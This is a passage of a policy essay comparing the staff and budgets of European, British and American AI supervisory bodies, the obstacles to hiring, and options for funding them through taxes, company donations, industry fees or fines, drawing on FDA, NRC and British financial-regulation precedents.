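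| US testing centre (CAISSI) | Probably fewer than 85 (July 2026) | $10 million a year, plus a loan |

The European figures come from a parliamentary answer by Commissioner Henna Virkkunen, which Pisonero Hernández reported in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*. Most of the AI Office's staff do not supervise models. The European Commission's *European AI Office* lists six units, including ones for robotics, health, innovation and "AI for Societal Good".

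Journalists have given slightly different counts of the supervisors. Stan (2026) reported in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* that the unit that evaluates models had 36 people, a month after Virkkunen had said "over 40". Fortune (2026) then reported that the Office was adding 38 people to monitor AI companies, but in late September The New York Times still put the safety unit at about 40. The new staff may have gone to other units or not yet started. The newspaper's investigation, summarised in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026), found that limits on staff and money had hampered enforcement.

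The British headcount figure is more than a year old. The institute had more than 100 technical staff by November 2026, so the headcount has probably grown.

The American headcount is an inference. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* reported in July 2026 that the UK institute had more than three times the American centre's staff and almost six times its funding. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) put the American budget at an eighth of the British one. The two funding ratios differ mainly because Transformer counted $15 million for the American centre, including half of a $10 million loan from a federal technology fund, while ABC News counted only the yearly $10 million. Both ratios imply a British budget of $80–90 million.

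The gap is about to widen, because HM Treasury promised the institute an additional £120 million in *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026). The announcement did not give a period for the funding, but if it were spread over three years, it would raise the institute's budget by more than half.

The three bodies do different work, so their totals are a poor guide to which country supervises AI best. Only the AI Office has to build cases that will survive in court. A fairer comparison would add the staff of Britain's data protection and communications regulators who work on AI, and the lawyers at the US Federal Trade Commission.

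British and American testers both examine models before release, which allows one comparison of their results. According to Transformer, the safety documents for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models listed several vulnerabilities that the British institute had found and none from the American centre. Money is a plausible reason for the difference, though the American testers may have reported faults privately. The centre has talented staff, including its head of AI safety, Paul Christiano, who once led OpenAI's work on alignment.

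### Why the jobs are hard to fill

Pay is the most obvious obstacle to hiring. In 2025 the AI Office advertised lightly taxed salaries of between $55,000 and $120,000, according to Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office*. Michael McNamara, a member of the European Parliament, said these would be good salaries in almost any other sector. Technical staff at the leading AI companies can easily earn more than $1 million a year. No plausible civil service pay scale will match that, so public bodies have to attract people who want the work for other reasons.

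Regulators can at least avoid making candidates wait. Hiring at the AI Office took several months, and some candidates accepted other jobs in the meantime. The worst delay was in hiring a lead scientific adviser. Applications closed in December 2024, and the Office did not fill the post until July 2026, 19 months later.

The Office also recruits only EU citizens. It faces political pressure to balance the 27 nationalities, although there is apparently no formal quota. Siddhi Pal of Interface, a European think tank, told Transformer that the pool of European AI talent was very small and that many of the best people left for the United States or for cities such as London and Paris. Few want to move to Brussels.

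Britain has fewer of these problems. The institute can hire people of nearly any nationality for many technical jobs and pays more than usual civil service rates. Its chair, Ian Hogarth, said the government had deliberately freed it from much of the normal bureaucracy. At least two people left the EU's AI Office for the institute in 2025.

In the United States the immediate constraint appears to be money. The centre requires American citizenship, which rules out many AI researchers, but NIST's *Careers at CAISSI* listed six teams on 30 September 2026, none of them hiring. FedScoop (2026) reported that the president's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, had told Congress in January that the centre could "certainly benefit from more resources".

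A regulator can buy some of the expertise it lacks, as the AI Office does with its testing contracts. But the Office still needs staff who can judge the quality of a contractor's tests, and many of the outsiders qualified to run those tests also work for the AI companies.

National regulators draw on the same small pool. Poland drafted a law to create a single AI regulator for everything from healthcare to policing. The Blavatnik School of Government's *The AI Act's enforcement gap* called this a gamble because one body would have to learn enough about every sector.

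Even with more staff, these bodies would still depend on companies for access. The British institute has no right to see a model, although its technical team is the largest of the three. The AI Office has that right but few people to use it.

### How many supervisors the AI Office needs

Pour Demain, one of the policy groups that asked the Commission for tougher enforcement, compared the AI Office's planned staff and budget with the enforcement work ahead and found both inadequate. Its study recommended at least 160 people for supervising general-purpose models by 2030, as Christoph reports, without giving the calculation behind the number.

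Axel Voss, a German member of the European Parliament, asked for at least 200 staff across the EU AI Office's compliance and safety units. Eight think tanks and dozens of experts later repeated the demand in an open letter, according to AI Founders' *EU AI Act má 36 úředníků* (2026).

A rough check suggests that 160 staff would not be excessive. The Office sent information requests to more than 30 companies in August 2026. Its safety unit has about 40 people, little more than one per company, and the same people have to develop tests, read risk reports and follow up incidents. A staff of 160 would provide about five per company. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission has traditionally stationed at least two inspectors at every operating nuclear plant, with many more specialists at headquarters.

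The comparison has limits, because only a handful of the 30 companies make models that could pose large-scale risks. If the Office concentrated on those, as some campaigners want, 40 people could examine each one quite closely. The larger number matters more if the Office is to check claims independently rather than wait for an accident. AI Founders, a Czech news site, expects a team of 36 to act mainly on complaints and thinks systematic checks would become possible at around 80. The site wrongly assumes that the 36 oversee all AI in Europe, when national authorities enforce most of the rules on products, but its point about complaints applies to models too.

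The Office has also taken on more work. In November 2025 it planned to hire 53 people to supervise additional AI systems centrally and run a scheme for testing new products, according to *EU’s AI Office seeks over 50 staff to support centralized operations* (Bertuzzi, 2025). That is fewer than half the 117 people national authorities would have needed for the supervision alone. Centralising supervision should avoid some duplication, but if 53 people are too few, the Office may borrow people from the safety unit.

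During the negotiations on the 2026 amendment, the European Parliament proposed a legal duty to give the Office adequate resources, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #99*. Campaigners could cite such a duty, but "adequate" is hard to enforce against the people who set the budget, so a dedicated source of money would be more reliable.

### Taxes and company donations

Taxes pay for most of the work on AI described so far. A tax-funded body does not depend on the companies it examines for money, and the legislature can stop funding an agency that performs badly. But the body competes with schools and hospitals for money each year, and its budget may have little to do with the size of the industry. Transformer reported that a ceiling set by the House Appropriations Committee kept the bill for the American testing centre at $20 million a year.

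Company donations are quicker to arrange. OpenAI contributed to Britain's Alignment Project, and the government has since accepted a larger donation. It is putting £100 million into a laboratory that will use AI to detect biological threats, and OpenAI and Anthropic will provide up to £200 million in credits for using their models, according to HM Treasury. The credits probably cost the companies less than their face value, and the laboratory can spend them only on the donors' products. This is acceptable for a laboratory that uses models as tools, but it would be a bad way to fund a body that decides whether those models are safe, because a donor can stop giving after an unwelcome result.

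### Fees from the regulated industry

A compulsory fee avoids that problem because a company cannot stop paying when it dislikes a decision. It also makes the companies that create the risk pay for supervision, and the income can grow with the industry. Even a levy of 0.05% of the imaginary developer's revenue would bring in $10 million a year, as much as Congress gives the American testing centre.

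The EU charges very large online platforms up to 0.05% of their worldwide net income for supervision under the Digital Services Act. The AI Act as adopted in 2024 has no equivalent fee for model developers. Copying the platform fee exactly would be a mistake. It depends on profit, so a fast-growing AI company that makes a loss would pay nothing.

The usual worry is that a regulator will be lenient with companies whose fees pay its staff. Three older regulators have charged fees for decades, and their records provide some evidence on whether this happens.

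The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) began charging drug companies in 1992, when patients and manufacturers were complaining about slow approvals. Companies pay a fee for each application and a yearly fee for approved products. The application fee for a new drug with clinical data is about $4.7 million in fiscal 2026. The fees cover roughly two-thirds of the agency's spending on human drugs. In return, the FDA agreed to deadlines, at first aiming to review 90% of ordinary applications within a year. The median time to approve an ordinary new drug fell from about 27 months in 1993 to 14 months in 2001.

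*Drug-Review Deadlines and Safety Problems* (Carpenter, Zucker and Avorn, 2008) compared drugs that the FDA approved in the two months before a deadline with drugs approved at other times. Drugs approved just before the deadline were more likely to need a serious safety warning later or to be withdrawn for safety reasons. FDA staff disputed the data, and the researchers corrected some of it but stood by their main result.

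Faster approval also helps patients. In *Cost-Benefit Analysis of the FDA*, Philipson, Berndt and colleagues (2008) estimated that earlier access to drugs under the fee system had saved between 140,000 and 310,000 years of life, while drugs later withdrawn as unsafe had taken at most 56,000. Both studies can be right, since the system could save lives overall even if hurried decisions near a deadline led to some deaths.

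Neither study shows that the FDA favoured companies because they paid it. The suspected harm comes from the deadlines, which a tax-funded agency could adopt too. But the deadlines came with the fees, and the FDA still negotiates its performance goals with the industry before Congress renews the system every five years. The industry also influenced how the FDA could spend the money. Until 2002, the FDA could not use the fees to monitor drugs after approval, which patients needed at least as much as quick reviews. An AI regulator could charge a fee without letting the companies negotiate its performance goals or how it spends the money.

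The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) recovers nearly all of its budget from the industry, except for some activities that Congress excludes. It bills companies about $300 an hour to review their applications and inspect their plants, and charges roughly $5 million a year for each operating reactor. The fees also pay for much of its safety research, so the industry finances studies it does not choose. The money goes to the Treasury and Congress sets the budget, so the NRC cannot grow by pleasing the companies it charges.

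The NRC has nevertheless been too accommodating at times. In 2001 its staff wanted the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio to shut down by the end of the year so that inspectors could look for cracks, but they let it run until February 2002. Workers then found that acid had eaten through the thick steel of the reactor's lid, leaving only a thin inner lining. The agency's inspector general concluded later that year that the NRC had allowed the delay largely to spare the owner the cost of an early shutdown.

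This looks like a symptom of capture, but the fees probably didn't cause it, since the owner would have owed its yearly fee either way. Taxes funded the old Atomic Energy Commission, which had to promote nuclear power, and critics still accused it of indulging the industry. A drawback of the hourly charge is that a company with an unfamiliar design pays for the time staff spend learning about it. In 2024 Congress ordered a lower rate for developers of advanced reactors. Hourly billing would suit AI badly because it would discourage developers from calling the regulator early about a strange test result.

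British financial regulation is the clearest test, because the firms fund all of it. The Financial Conduct Authority gets no taxpayer money and sets its fees after consulting the industry. Its predecessor, the Financial Services Authority, had the same arrangement and supervised the banks badly before the 2008 crisis. In *The Failure of the Royal Bank of Scotland* (2011), the agency admitted that it had assigned too few staff to the bank. It also described sustained political pressure to regulate with a "light touch" and protect London's competitive position.

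The regulator could have raised more money but did not use that power enough, partly because politicians wanted gentle supervision. Being funded by fees did not protect it from political pressure. In 2023 Parliament added to that pressure by giving the Financial Conduct Authority a secondary duty to support British economic growth and competitiveness.

The three cases suggest that a regulator's instructions matter more than who pays it, but they can't prove that fees are harmless, because none can be compared with a tax-funded regulator that did the same job. A small AI industry would add another risk. Thousands of firms share the cost of British financial regulation, but two or three companies might pay most of an AI levy, and the regulator would lose revenue if one of them failed or left the country. The legislature could set the budget first and divide the cost among whichever companies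 remain, as is done for American reactors, or cover the shortfall from taxes.

### Keeping the money from fines

Fines could also pay for enforcement. If each of the 160 supervisors that Pour Demain wants cost $150,000 a year, one fine of $600 million would pay for all of them for 25 years. Letting the regulator keep a sum that large would be unwise, because officials would have a reason to pursue rich companies over dangerous ones and to prefer a large settlement to an order that fixes the problem.

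Income from fines would also be erratic. The US Crime Victims Fund depends mainly on criminal fines. In its *Explanatory Statement for Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies Appropriations Bill, 2027*, the Senate Appropriations Committee makes $1.95 billion available from the fund but expresses concern about its health and its ability to keep supporting victims. A regulator that relied on fines would have the same problem and would run short of money when companies obeyed the law.

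Some governments let regulators keep a limited share of the fines they impose. Italian law reserves half the proceeds of data protection fines for the authority's inspections, other enforcement work and public education. If the €15 million fine on OpenAI had stood, that share would have been €7.5 million. In Britain, fines on financial firms once reduced the fees that other firms paid to the regulator. The government changed the rule in 2012, after banks paid very large fines for manipulating interest rates. The regulator now keeps only enough to cover its enforcement costs and passes the rest to the Treasury.
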